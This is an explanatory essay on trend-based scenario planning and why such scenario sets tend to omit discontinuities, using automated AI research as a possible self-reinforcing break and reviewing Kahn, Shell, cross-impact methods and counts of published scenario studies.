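# Trend-based scenario sets and discontinuities in AI progress

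## What are trend-based scenario sets, and what counts as a discontinuity?

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, without a claim that it will. Governments, companies and research groups usually publish several together as a scenario set, which covers the range of futures they think worth planning for. Many sets are trend-based, meaning that they extend past trends in measured quantities, such as population, energy use or computing power, into the future at different rates. People planning for artificial intelligence (AI) do the same when they ask what happens if progress stalls, continues at its current pace or speeds up somewhat.

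A discontinuity is a departure from a past trend that extending the trend would not have predicted. A scenario set has a continuity bias if it contains only futures that unfold gradually from the present. Critics have suspected trend-based sets of this bias for decades, in energy, climate, politics and technology. There is now more reason to take the suspicion seriously for AI, because AI systems do some of the research that produces better AI systems.

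### Forecasts, scenarios and sets

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and people act on it directly. The Democrats who drafted the party's 1964 platform worked from a projection of American output and tax revenue that left about $5.5 billion a year uncommitted, and they wrote their promises to fit. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, one of the drafters, described this in a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the proceedings of a commission on long-range problems.

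A scenario describes one set of conditions for testing a plan, and a scenario set tests whether the plan survives several. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of research on scenario planning, traces the formal use of the word "scenario" to the late 1950s. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, were then describing states of the world in which rival weapons systems or strategies would have to perform. Nobody had to expect any of these states to occur. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) compared 77 published definitions and found broad agreement that scenarios are plausible, internally consistent stories about a future shaped largely by outside forces, and that they come in sets whose members differ in some meaningful way. A set whose members differ only in the slope of one trend line only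 barely meets that last condition.

Forecasters and scenario writers both use trend extrapolation, which projects a quantity by continuing the pattern fitted to its past values. It can work very well. In the discussion where Moynihan spoke, the oceanographer Roger Revelle extrapolated the carbon dioxide content of the air and expected about 25 per cent more in 2000 than in 1900, which is almost exactly what happened. He could give only a range for the resulting warming, from a few tenths of a degree to three or four degrees, because it depended on causes that nobody yet understood well.

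Most sets contain a baseline scenario, in which present trends and policies continue, and the other scenarios are variations on it. Futurists tend to look down on the baseline. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins concede that it rarely comes true in full, but they defend it as the most plausible single scenario because surprises will change only some aspects of the future. They note that the world at the time they wrote resembled the 1950s more than futurists had expected.

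### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, gave the word "scenario" its modern use. According to one account repeated by Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the term after Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised telling a story instead of forecasting. The technique moved from thermonuclear defence into company planning from the late 1960s. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) reconstructs that move from archives.

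The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous, with Pierre Wack and Ted Newland leading the work. Wack argued for scenarios as an alternative to relying on forecasts. In *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), he granted that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but observed that since the early 1970s their errors had become more frequent and sometimes enormous. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) recounts his stronger claim that forecasts tend to fail when people need them most. One of Shell's scenarios had anticipated the tripling of oil prices that followed the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Planners have told that story ever since, though one successful scenario at one company is weak evidence for a method.

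*The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the methods developed in these years into three schools. In intuitive logics, the tradition of RAND and Shell, a group reasons its way to a few plausible stories about forces outside its control. La Prospective, which Gaston Berger began in France and Michel Godet developed, starts from the futures people would prefer and relies more on formal analysis. In probabilistic modified trends, which Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer originated, analysts extrapolate a trend, then adjust it using the estimated probabilities of events that might disturb it.

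The schools disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, and so do practitioners who otherwise worked alike. Wack insisted that scenarios should have none. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recounts that a General Electric team assigned intuitive probabilities to its four scenarios for the American consumer market of 1980. The disagreement matters when a scenario set is later judged, because a scenario without a probability is very hard to prove wrong.

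### The surprise-free projection

Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who built trend-based scenarios themselves, gave the clearest statement of what such scenarios leave out. In *The Next Thirty-Three Years* (1967), an essay written at the Hudson Institute that looked ahead to the year 2000, they listed thirteen long-run trends that they expected to continue, among them urbanisation, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and the growing capacity for mass destruction. They then projected population, national product and similar quantities, choosing extrapolations that continued smoothly from the world of their day. They called the result a "surprise-free" projection, meaning one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility.

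That definition is comparative, but readers easily take it to mean that the projection is likely. Suppose thirty independent upheavals each have a 10 per cent chance of happening over a third of a century. The future in which none of them happens is more likely than any other single combination, but its probability is only about 4 per cent. Kahn and Wiener recognised this. They wrote that a real thirty-three-year period without many political and technological surprises would be very surprising, and they recommended the projection to sceptics mainly as a norm to argue with.

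They also published a list of what they left out. The projection "excludes precisely the kinds of dramatic or surprising events that dominated" the years from 1900 to 1966. The list included invasion and war, revolution, famine, depression, cheap doomsday weapons, new mass movements and any psychologically upsetting effect of new technology. It also included a dynamic China growing at 10 per cent a year. China then grew at very nearly that rate for the last two decades of the century. They judged that hardly anyone speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of the great events of the following third of a century.

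Kahn and Wiener arranged eight variations around their baseline, the "Standard World", in which the world became more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered. Even the disordered worlds contained no large central war, and the ten major powers followed roughly the same growth paths in all of them. They acknowledged that the variations stayed within or fairly close to the surprise-free projection.

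The exercise still had some value. Simply extending past population growth gave 7.2 billion people in 2000. The surprise-free projection, which took account of what demographers then expected, gave 6.4 billion, closer to the true number of about 6.1 billion. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half of the hundred inventions they listed as likely were judged good and timely forecasts, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communication were.

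### Jumps, trend breaks and structural change

A discontinuity can take several forms, and they leave different marks in the data.

A jump is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The atomic bombs of 1945 released several thousand times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, after centuries in which chemists had improved explosives by small factors. Fred Iklé pointed out, in an essay published alongside Kahn and Wiener's, that H. G. Wells had written of "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel after reading a popular book on radium. Wells arrived at the idea by thinking about physics and war, and he could not have reached it by extending a curve of explosive power. An event can therefore be a discontinuity relative to a trend even if people could have foreseen it.

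A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of growth, without a jump in level. Industrialisation is the clearest example. Kahn and Wiener cite the observation that until the last two or three centuries, no large society had produced more than the equivalent of $200 per person a year, in 1960s dollars. Industrial countries rose above that level through modest but sustained annual growth, with no leap in any single year.

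Structural change is a change in the causes that produce a trend, so that its past values no longer guide its future. In the 1960s a handful of Western companies largely controlled the price of crude oil, and it moved little. By 1973 control was passing to the governments of the exporting countries, and twenty years of stable prices had become a poor guide to the next two years. The sudden rise in price was a jump, and the shift in control that caused it was the structural change. Bishop and colleagues describe the same problem using a simple model that predicts *Y* from *X* by the formula *Y* = *a* + *bX*, with *b* estimated from history. If the relation between *X* and *Y* changes, *b* can change completely, but the model will still make predictions with the old value.

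Change can be very fast without involving a jump. In exponential growth, the doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double, stays constant. In self-reinforcing growth, each gain makes the next one faster, so the doubling time shrinks. Suppose one quantity doubles every twelve months, while another takes twelve months to double the first time and a quarter less time for each later doubling than for the one before. After two years, the first has grown fourfold and the second a little over fivefold, and noisy data could easily hide the difference. After three and a half years, the first has grown about 11-fold and the second about 150-fold. The second curve is smooth throughout, but it rises without bound as it approaches four years, so some limit outside the formula must take over.

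A gradual slowdown can also be a historic change. In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) projected that the growth rate of world population would peak between 1975 and 1985 and that population would then level off over a century or two. They called such turning points the critical watersheds of world history, but still classed the projection as surprise-free and largely business-as-usual. So a scenario set may include fast or momentous change without a jump, and anyone who checks it only for jumps will misjudge it.

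### Measuring AI progress

Whether a change looks like a jump also depends on the measure. If an AI system must get fifty steps right in a row to finish a job, and its error rate falls from 10 per cent per step to 1 per cent over several versions, its chance of finishing rises from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. An engineer who plots errors per step sees steady improvement, but an employer who hands over only jobs that the system finishes more than half the time sees it go from useless to very useful between one version and the next.

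The time horizon, a common measure of AI capability, turns passes and failures on individual tasks into a continuous quantity. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to the AI system, fit a curve relating success to task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. People can then extrapolate the horizon using its doubling time. The horizon depends on the choice of tasks and success rate. A system with a horizon of several hours at 50 per cent will have a shorter one at 80 per cent.

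Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of developing better AI systems. It is the central case for trend-based AI scenarios because it would be a structural change in the trend they extrapolate. Past progress came from human researchers using growing amounts of computing power. If AI systems took over the research, they would become one of the main inputs to their own development. Progress would then become self-reinforcing if each gain in ability sped up research more than the rising difficulty of the remaining problems slowed it down. Otherwise, progress could continue at its old pace or even slow. Extrapolating the time horizon cannot show which would happen, because the fitted data come mostly from years when people did the research.

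### Three ways a set can fail

The simplest way for a scenario set to fail is to contain no discontinuity of the kind that matters, but this is a fault only if the set claims to cover a wider range of futures than it does. *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes trend scenarios, also called surprise-free, from "peripheral" scenarios, which follow a discontinuous path. It accepts that conventional scenarios suit an organisation that wants to fine-tune an existing strategy. However, many of the roughly 70 scenario studies it examined claimed to offer alternative futures but were at best marginally unconventional.

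Predicting a discontinuity is risky too, because such alarms are often false. In 1961, when American unemployment was high, many people feared that automation was about to eliminate jobs on a large scale. Government statisticians found no sign of this in their productivity figures, and Moynihan recalled that they turned out to know more than the alarmists.

A set can also include a discontinuity but make its size arbitrary or mild. VISIONS, a project for the European Commission that ended in 2001, wrote three scenarios for Europe over fifty years and added breaks such as extreme climatic change and the failure of European integration. The team presented these breaks alongside the scenarios as teasers to stimulate the imagination. Van Notten and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the project, report criticism that the choice of breaks was somewhat arbitrary. A planner can do little with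 a break whose size and timing have no stated basis. Mild discontinuities are a harder problem to notice. If an AI scenario set had a branch called "acceleration" in which progress was a fifth faster than in the baseline, a reader checking for acceleration would see the branch and not ask whether it was large enough.

Finally, users may ignore a discontinuity even when a scenario set describes it well. The European Environment Agency cites research suggesting that managers may reject scenarios that identify threats for which they have no viable response, which is a problem for anyone writing about the more extreme AI futures. Shell's well-known success partly fits this pattern. According to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026), senior leaders took more ownership of the scenarios that came after the oil-price one, and those later scenarios had a far deeper impact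 on the company, though they were perhaps less farsighted. Readers cannot detect this kind of failure from a published set. They need evidence of what organisations did with their scenarios, which is scarce. Among the 52 works it reviewed, the agency found only one empirical study that concretely assessed how scenario use affected an organisation's performance, and it covered British water suppliers and computer consultancies.

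## How do scenario methods turn trends into futures, and where do breaks drop out?

Bishop and colleagues identified 23 techniques for developing scenarios and sorted them into eight categories. Trend-based sets rely on only a few of these, and each has identifiable steps where a discontinuity tends to disappear. Sometimes the arithmetic removes it, regardless of who applies the method. In other cases the method allows for a discontinuity, but its users leave it out. Changing the method can fix the first problem but may not fix the second.

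### High, middle and low variants

In the simplest method, an analyst fits a growth rate to past values of a measured quantity, extends it to get the baseline, then repeats the calculation with a somewhat higher and a somewhat lower rate. This gives three diverging curves. According to *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a critique of global scenario studies, forecasts of population, energy and agriculture in the 1980s generally followed smooth paths of this kind.

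All three curves in the fan assume a constant growth rate, so the fan leaves out futures in which the rate changes. Suppose the baseline doubles every 12 months, the low variant every 18 months and the high variant every 8, but the quantity is self-reinforcing, like the one in the earlier example whose doubling time shrank by a quarter at each step. For about two years and nine months it stays inside the fan, and planners who check their scenarios against the data will conclude that the set is working. Nine months later, it has grown about 150-fold from the start, compared with 38-fold in the high variant.

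If the planners had drawn a high variant steep enough to reach 150-fold growth after three and a half years, it would have shown about 18-fold growth after two years, when actual growth was a little over fivefold. They would probably have discarded it by then as too extreme. Variants with constant rates cannot follow accelerating growth like this, however far apart the rates are.

The analyst chooses how far apart to set them and how many trends to vary. *Critical and strategic factors for scenario development and discontinuity tracing* uses the term "hidden discontinuity" for developments that arise from gradual processes or from several individually unspectacular trends. If an output depends on three inputs multiplied together, and each input ends up 50 per cent above its baseline, the output is more than three times its own baseline. An analyst who varies one input at a time will miss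 this combined effect.

### Adjusting a baseline for possible events

Ted Gordon invented trend impact analysis to account for events that plain extrapolation ignores. Its users have included the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Federal Aviation Administration. As Bishop and colleagues describe it, an analyst takes a baseline and a possible event, and estimates when the event would first visibly change the trend, when its effect would be largest and how large, and when the effect would settle and at what size. The analyst then calculates a new trend line and compares it with the baseline.

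The discontinuity disappears if the analyst then merges the two lines into a single projection, weighting each by its probability. If the baseline is 100 and an event with a probability of 0.2 would add 50 per cent, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110, but the actual figure will be either 100 or 150. A plan built for 110 will be slightly too large if the event does not happen and far too small if it does.

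Uncertain timing smooths the line further. If the event is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, the expected value climbs by one point a year, from 100 to 110, even though every future that includes the event has a 50-point jump. Events with opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. Adding a second, independent event that also has a probability of 0.2 but would halve the figure brings the expected value back to 99, almost exactly the baseline, although there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one event will happen.

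Analysts can publish the line that reaches 150 as a separate scenario instead of averaging. A more basic limit is that the method requires them to estimate an event's largest effect and its settled effect, which assumes that the effect eventually levels off. That assumption suits a new tax. But if AI systems took over AI research and progress became self-reinforcing, the effect might keep growing for the whole period that planners cared about, and the analyst would have to make up a ceiling.

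### Letting events affect each other

Events also affect each other's probability. Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 to account for this. One of its first applications was a card game that an aluminium company gave away. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event on a card had happened. If it had, they turned the card over to see which other events had become more or less likely.

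The professional version, which Gordon (1994) describes in *Cross-Impact Method*, works in much the same way. Experts first choose a set of events, usually between 10 and 40, and estimate the probability of each one by some future year. For every ordered pair, they then estimate how the first event would change the probability of the second, which takes 1,560 judgements for 40 events. In Gordon's example, one event has a probability of 0.25, which rises to 0.60 if another event occurs, so its odds rise from 1:3 to 3:2, a factor of 4.5. A computer picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, and multiplies the odds of all the others by the appropriate factors. It continues until it has decided every event, then repeats the whole process many times and counts how often each event occurred.

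This can produce discontinuities that no single expert expected, because one unlikely event can set off several others. The method can also show when an expert underestimates the probability of a break. Suppose an expert gives one event a probability of 0.6 and another a probability of 0.5, but also believes that the first would make the second certain. These judgements are inconsistent. If the expert keeps that belief and the first estimate, the second probability must rise to at least 0.6.

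But Gordon warns that the study will completely exclude any influence left out of the event set, so analysts have to list a break for the study to include it. In the standard procedure, whether each event occurs is also settled only once per run, which suits a chain of events better than a loop like that between AI and AI research. To represent a loop, analysts would have to split it into a series of separate events or use one of the later versions of the method that track quantities over time.

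Even a break that gets through the calculation can disappear when someone writes up the results. In 1972 Murray Turoff generated scenarios from a cross-impact matrix by assuming that events with a probability of at least 0.5 happened and the rest did not. If twenty independent events each have a probability of 0.2, four of them will happen on average, but none will happen in a scenario built by this rule. The rule mechanically reproduces Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection. It is easy to avoid, because each computer run already produces a complete scenario with its own mixture of likely and unlikely events.

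### The two-axis matrix

Most scenario practitioners skip this arithmetic and use the two-axis matrix. The matrix comes from Pierre Wack's work at Shell, and Peter Schwartz popularized it in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). A team lists the forces that could shape its future and picks the two it considers most important and most uncertain. It gives each force two extreme outcomes, crosses them to produce four cells, and writes a story for each cell.

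A team working on AI could easily include a discontinuity by making one of its axes "AI systems take over AI research, or they do not". Half of its scenarios would then contain the break. However, a force that could go either way seems more uncertain than an event with a 5 per cent chance of happening, so the selection rule tends to exclude the unlikely event even if its consequences would be much larger. There are also only two axes, and Bishop and colleagues call it "devilishly hard" to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions.

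The team also has to choose between outcomes that could happen together when it uses a matrix. A country can become less religious on average while its religious minority becomes more devout and more politically powerful. If the axis runs from "more secular" to "more religious", that country fits no obvious cell.

### Morphological analysis and the consistency test

Morphological analysis can combine any number of uncertainties, not just two. The team makes each uncertainty a column, lists several possible outcomes in it, and forms a scenario by taking one outcome from every column. Five columns with three outcomes each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, some of which may be futures nobody on the team would have thought of. Hughes (2011), in *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios*, credits computer tools of this general kind with uncovering important factors and outcomes that people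 miss when they rely on intuition.

243 scenarios are too many to write up, so the team discards most of them, usually by deleting combinations it considers inconsistent. TUHH's *Method Scenario Analysis* (2019), a method sheet from Hamburg University of Technology, describes this as how the technique reduces complexity. MORPHOL, a program by the French futurist Michel Godet, lets users exclude combinations they consider impossible and favour those they consider more likely.

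Ruling out a single pair of outcomes removes many combinations. Suppose a team's columns include the growth of computing power and the pace of AI progress. The team decides that computing power cannot stall while AI progress accelerates, because more computing power has driven past progress. This removes 27 of the 243 combinations, including every future in which AI systems find much more efficient methods that make up for the missing hardware.

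The objection that AI progress cannot speed up while hardware stagnates is a prediction that a past relationship will continue, not a point of logic. Such a future contradicts only the historical pattern, and the purpose of including a structural change is to ask what happens if a pattern like that ends. By contrast, a future in which energy use doubles and nobody produces the extra energy contradicts itself, so the team loses nothing by deleting it. A consistency test treats both cases the same way because it records only that somebody marked the pair as incompatible, not why.

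Postma and Liebl (2005), in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?*, took the Shell approach as typical of mainstream practice. They argued that it has trouble with simultaneous trends and countertrends, and with trends or clusters of trends that nobody thought of beforehand. They suggested that the requirements of causality and consistency may be part of the reason, and proposed building scenarios that deliberately include "paradoxical" trends. The European Environment Agency summarises their argument in stronger terms, saying that the standard approach tends systematically to exclude surprising or paradoxical developments as inconsistent or logically impossible. It adds that claims of inconsistency can be highly subjective and may prove irrelevant once a larger group discusses them.

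This seems right as far as it goes, but some test is necessary because a set full of self-contradictory futures would be useless to a planner. Morphological analysis has to reduce the number of combinations somehow. A team can catch the habit of treating past correlations as logical rules by asking what exactly would make each deleted pair impossible.

### Models fitted to the past

A simulation model replaces the single trend with equations that link many variables. Modellers estimate the coefficients from historical data, supply values for outside influences such as population or interest rates, and run the model forward. They can produce further scenarios by changing the outside influences, the coefficients or the model's structure. In practice they often change the outside influences. *Global Discontinuity* describes the emissions scenarios that the UN's climate panel (IPCC) published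 in the 1990s as simple variations on population, economic output, the spread of technology and similar quantities.

*Global Discontinuity* is especially critical of integrated assessment models, which connect the economy, energy use and the climate. These use continuous equations calibrated to past patterns, and the paper calls them "blind to structural discontinuity". Calibration is probably a bigger problem than continuity, since a continuous equation can still generate explosive growth. A model of automated AI research needs a coefficient for how much faster research goes when AI systems do nearly all of it, and there is no past period from which to estimate that.

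In an interview published by the analytics company ORTEC, a Shell energy modeller named Haigh describes the debate about which past relationships would persist through an energy transition and which might change. Haigh's answer was to keep more of the inputs outside the model. The Shell team comes up with the story first, then uses the model to represent it and test whether it is consistent and plausible. A break can enter the scenario only if someone on the team imagines it, because the model will not generate one. If the test relies on relationships that the break would have ended, it can also make the story more like the past.

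According to guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, quantitative scenarios often do not go beyond extrapolating trends, and scenarios are often surprise-free. The guidance lists both among the weaknesses of scenario analysis.

*Global Discontinuity* attributes continuity bias to mathematical convenience, a belief that the world changes gradually, scientific caution about speculation, and the need for political acceptance. Governments take part in many of these assessments, and the need for consensus among them ruled out even imaginative titles for one set of IPCC scenarios. The paper bases this diagnosis on the collective experience of its authors, who are campaigning for a different approach, and it does not measure how much each cause contributes. It also acknowledges that business and military scenarios, which it hardly examines, may pay more attention to surprises.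 Still, all the causes except mathematical convenience concern people and institutions, so they would also affect teams that use no models.

### Inside the scenario teams

Researchers in the Netherlands have sat in on scenario teams at work, so there is some direct evidence on this. The Dutch government relies heavily on official planning agencies to assess the future, and newspapers sometimes put the agencies' studies on the front page.

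Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), in *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, followed futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research for two years. They found that three interpretations of the axes coexisted, as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" and a "foundation", although textbooks describe agreeing on two axes as a way to bring different views of the future into line. According to the European Environment Agency, these interpretations contradicted each other, and the project went ahead without consensus, producing several publications that treated the axes differently. Since colleagues in one institute could use the same matrix in three ways, the matrix did not determine what they wrote, so it is hard to blame the matrix itself for whatever a scenario set leaves out.

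The wider study by van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster (2007), in *Dealing with prognostic uncertainty*, shows more clearly how breaks disappear. Between 2001 and 2005, two of the researchers recorded meetings, collected e-mails and interviewed staff at several Dutch agencies. The study distinguishes "historic determinism", in which the past dictates the future, from "futuristic difference", in which it does not. Almost everyone claimed to practise futuristic difference. Futurists treated the word "prediction" as taboo and dismissed rival studies as trend extrapolations.

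In one meeting of eight futurists, only one consistently defended historic determinism. He said historical trends should be the yardstick, and rejected scenarios that violated them as unrealistic or as "a completely new reality". The others objected. One asked, "Why would new circumstances always fit with current trends?" Another called the first man's attitude trend prognosis and said the group did not want that. But both also argued from the trend. The one who had asked the question defended a choice in one of the scenarios by saying it was the trend, and the other said scenarios became less realistic the further they moved from the average trend.

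Discontinuity fared even worse. Van Asselt and colleagues report that the idea appealed to futurists, especially early in a project, but that they increasingly dismissed radical outlooks as exotic, implausible or unrealistic as the work went on. A few people argued seriously for such outlooks and seemed frustrated by the conventional results. *Accommodating or compromising change* (2011), which draws on similar observations, describes the same sequence, in which a team sets out to imagine a different future and retreats to historic determinism. It calls this retreat a major pitfall for futurists in general.

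Several ordinary working practices contribute to this. The teams consulted outside institutes to gain support for their numbers, and one futurist noticed that the extremes of the uncertainty ranges disappeared as they did so. When a team faced large uncertainties about how pollution affects health and ecosystems, one member proposed relying on an agreed European norm. A colleague complained that this did not solve the problem, and the first replied that they had at least "got rid of that very large uncertainty". At a workshop, 18 futurists agreed that their profession tended to see its task as keeping a system within its limits through careful control. The researchers associated this outlook with neglect of shocks and new kinds of risk.

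All these practices require somebody to defend a break at every review, while the trend needs no defence. If a radical scenario has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each of five rounds of comments, it has about a one in six chance of being in the published set, even if no reviewer is particularly hostile. *The Past, the Present and the Future*, a chapter of *Foresight in Action* by van Asselt, van 't Klooster and colleagues, adds that futurists do not usually reflect explicitly on what they assume about time. That may help explain why the people in the meeting did not notice they were using the argument they had just rejected.

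These studies cover a few agencies in one country, and the researchers do not claim that the agencies represent the whole field. The studies show that teams can drop breaks without any formal test while sincerely believing that they have moved beyond extrapolation. They do not show whether the teams were wrong to drop them, since most breaks that people can imagine never happen, and some of the discarded outlooks may have deserved to be discarded.

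### Methods invented to escape extrapolation

Defenders of scenario planning can reply that much of this criticism applies to forecasts presented as scenarios. The narrative tradition began because analysts could not answer the important questions by extrapolating trends. Hughes describes how Herman Kahn treated intuition as a legitimate tool where data were missing or models reached their limits. There was no series of past nuclear wars to extrapolate from. Kahn's "escalation ladder" divided a crisis into seven stages separated by thresholds, so discontinuities were built into it. RAND also ran war games in which people played the leaders on each side, because formal models represented human decisions poorly.

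Derbyshire gives a theoretical version of this reply in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, which draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle to defend the use of plausibility instead of probability and the attention to possible extreme outcomes. On this view, a scenario does not have to be likely to be included. That would rule out the averaging in trend impact analysis and Turoff's cut-off at 0.5, because both need probabilities.

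The reply rebuts the claim that scenario methods as such exclude discontinuities, since narrative methods do not. One comparison of published scenario sets found surprises almost entirely in those that teams had developed intuitively. But plausibility is also a judgement, and the Dutch futurists cited plausibility when they rejected radical outlooks. *Improving scenario methodology* (Wright, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) reports a concern, based on neuroscience, that near-term scenarios built on memories of the past may seem more plausible than they should, because remembering is easier than imagining. If so, teams that stop assigning probabilities remove one filter but keep another, plausibility, which is harder to inspect.

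Kahn's career illustrates how much depends on the person using a scenario method. He wrote about thermonuclear war when most people preferred not to think about it, but a few years later he left any such war out of the surprise-free projection and its variations. The later work had a different purpose, and he chose his method to suit it.

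## How often do published scenario sets include discontinuities?

The Dutch researchers watched futurists drop radical outlooks as they worked, but enough of those outlooks might survive for published sets to contain a fair number of discontinuities. Only a few people have checked finished sets. Depending on what they counted as a discontinuity, some found one in half of the studies, while others found one in about one in seven scenarios.

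### A count of 22 studies

*The Future Shocks* (van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt, 2005) provides the most direct count. It compared 22 scenario studies, and the European Environment Agency reports that 11 of them included discontinuities. The count is of whole studies, so it does not show how many scenarios in each study included a discontinuity or how large the discontinuities were.

The three researchers classified the studies using the typology that van Notten and colleagues had published two years earlier. Of the 11 studies with discontinuities, seven were meant to raise awareness and four to help their audience see where it could influence the future. Teams had developed ten of the 11 intuitively, relying on group sessions and qualitative knowledge. None of the model-based studies in the sample included a discontinuity.

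The evidence that models remove discontinuities and discussion preserves them depends on how many of the 22 studies were intuitive and how many were model-based, which the agency does not report. If 20 were intuitive, we would expect about ten of the 11 studies with discontinuities to be intuitive even if the process made no difference. If only three were model-based, the probability that all three would fall among the 11 studies without discontinuities by chance would be about one in nine. If eight were model-based, the probability that all eight would do so would be about one in 2,000.

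The figure of one half is also imprecise. Even if the 22 studies had been a random sample of all scenario studies, a count of 11 would be compatible with a true share of about 28 to 72 per cent.

Van Notten (2005), in *Writing on the Wall*, a doctoral thesis from the same research, concluded that scenarios do not consider discontinuity "as a matter of course". This claim is weaker than saying they systematically exclude it, and it fits the count better. Van Notten also argues that disruptive change is common in history. Few Europeans 25 years earlier would have predicted the collapse of communism, the wars in the former Yugoslavia or the single currency. Kahn and Wiener had made the same point about their own thirty-three-year projection.

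### National security studies

Military planners have more reason than most to think about surprises. *Global Discontinuity*, by Rothman and colleagues, left open the possibility that business and military scenarios contain more of them, and there is some evidence on whether military scenarios do.

An addendum to *New World Coming* (1999), a report by the Hart-Rudman Commission on US national security, examined 20 scenario studies of American national security. According to the European Environment Agency, the addendum found that all 20 tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely focused on possibilities that could produce "startling emergent behaviour". Five of the studies followed Shell's narrative method very closely and six used variants of it. So narrative methods do not guarantee discontinuities, even if most of the discontinuities in the 22-study comparison came from teams that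 worked intuitively.

The commission's finding is a judgement about emphasis and cannot be turned into a percentage. It also depends on what counts as a current concern. The commission's main report warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States two years before 11 September 2001. Terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, so a strict reader could have classed that warning as an extrapolation too.

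In *All Possible Wars?*, Tangredi (2000) surveyed the same field to prepare for the Pentagon's 2001 defence review, comparing 36 studies of the future security environment, nearly all published between 1996 and 2000. Tangredi identified 16 points on which most of the studies agreed and nine on which there was no clear majority, then checked these against more than 300 other sources. Tangredi also searched the literature for "wild cards", meaning unpredictable events that could present a considerable challenge, and devoted a chapter to the most frequently mentioned ones.

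The defence literature therefore did contain breaks, but Tangredi built the main scenario from majority views, so a break that appeared in ten of the 36 studies would have been left out. The wild cards were meant to help planners develop hedging strategies alongside the main plan. This at least keeps planners aware of the breaks, but it only helps if somebody pays for the hedges.

None of these counts covers companies, so the question remains open for business.

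### Emissions scenarios and continuity bias

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), the best-known environmental set, left out discontinuities by explicitly excluding "outlying", "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios found in the literature.

Raskin and Swart (2020), in *Excluded futures*, call this tendency in assessments of climate, biodiversity and energy "continuity bias". They compare these assessments with three pairs of scenarios from the Global Scenario Group, an international team formed in 1995. In the first pair, present values and economic patterns continue, guided either by markets or by sustainability policies. In the second, crises get out of control and end in authoritarian rule or collapse. In the third, societies reorganise around different values, either in self-sufficient communities or in a renewed global civilisation. Raskin and Swart argue that mainstream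 assessments almost never include scenarios outside the first pair. Their debate article supports this claim with examples and citations but does not provide a count.

Rothman and colleagues describe how discontinuities have come and gone in global studies over five decades. Studies in the 1970s, such as *The Limits to Growth*, depicted major changes in society. Those of the early 1980s were largely surprise-free, and in 1986 participants at a workshop in Sweden tried to describe surprising futures. Scenarios became continuous again after the Global Scenario Group's work in the 1990s. In the 2010s climate researchers developed the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines now used in much climate research. Some colleagues urged them to include unexpectedly fast technological change or radical political change, and two critics complained that the storylines "run on like clockwork" to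 the end of the century. The final narratives had some breadth, but the simulations stayed continuous.

This history also depends on impressions. Rothman and colleagues credit the scenario sets of the early 2000s, including the IPCC's, with some "divergence from trends" in their summary table, but in the text they describe the same sets as following smooth paths from the present.

### Coding 342 environmental scenarios

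Lauer, de Castro and Carpintero (2024), in *Between continuous presents and disruptive futures*, used a much larger sample and a written coding rule. They looked for English-language academic works from 2000 to early 2024 that contained a global environmental storyline running to at least 2050. They kept 243 works from 2,813 search results and a few later additions. These works contained 993 scenarios, 342 of them distinct.

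They coded each of the 342 scenarios on 48 variables and combined these into three scales, for the economy, the system of government and the view of nature. Each scale runs from the present, which they characterise as capitalist, run by nation states and centred on human beings, to its opposite. 294 scenarios, or 86 per cent, fell on the present-day side of all three scales. Another 37 crossed to the other side on one scale, five on two and five on all three. The remaining scenario, from a study of 140 science-fiction films, did not fit the scheme. In it, a superior civilisation or organism outpaces or controls humanity.

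When a scenario did not mention a variable, the coders assigned that variable its present-day value, which makes it hard for a scenario to count as a break. For example, the economic scale adds up 11 features, each normally worth plus or minus one, so a scenario that reversed five of them and did not mention the other six would score +1 and still count as capitalist. Lauer and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may overstate continuity bias, but they report that scenarios departing from the present on one feature tended to depart on others, and that their main findings held when they varied the assumptions.

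A bigger difficulty is that the scales measure institutions, which can stay the same through a very large discontinuity. If economic growth tripled within ten years under the same governments and kind of ownership, the scenario would count as a continuation of the present. So would one in which AI systems took over AI research inside existing companies, but a gradual move to common ownership over 80 years would count as a break. The 86 per cent even includes scenarios called *Climate Wars* and *Totalitarian society*, because their worlds are more state-centred than today's. The figure shows that researchers seldom imagine different institutions, but it is a poor estimate of how often they leave out sudden or self-reinforcing change.

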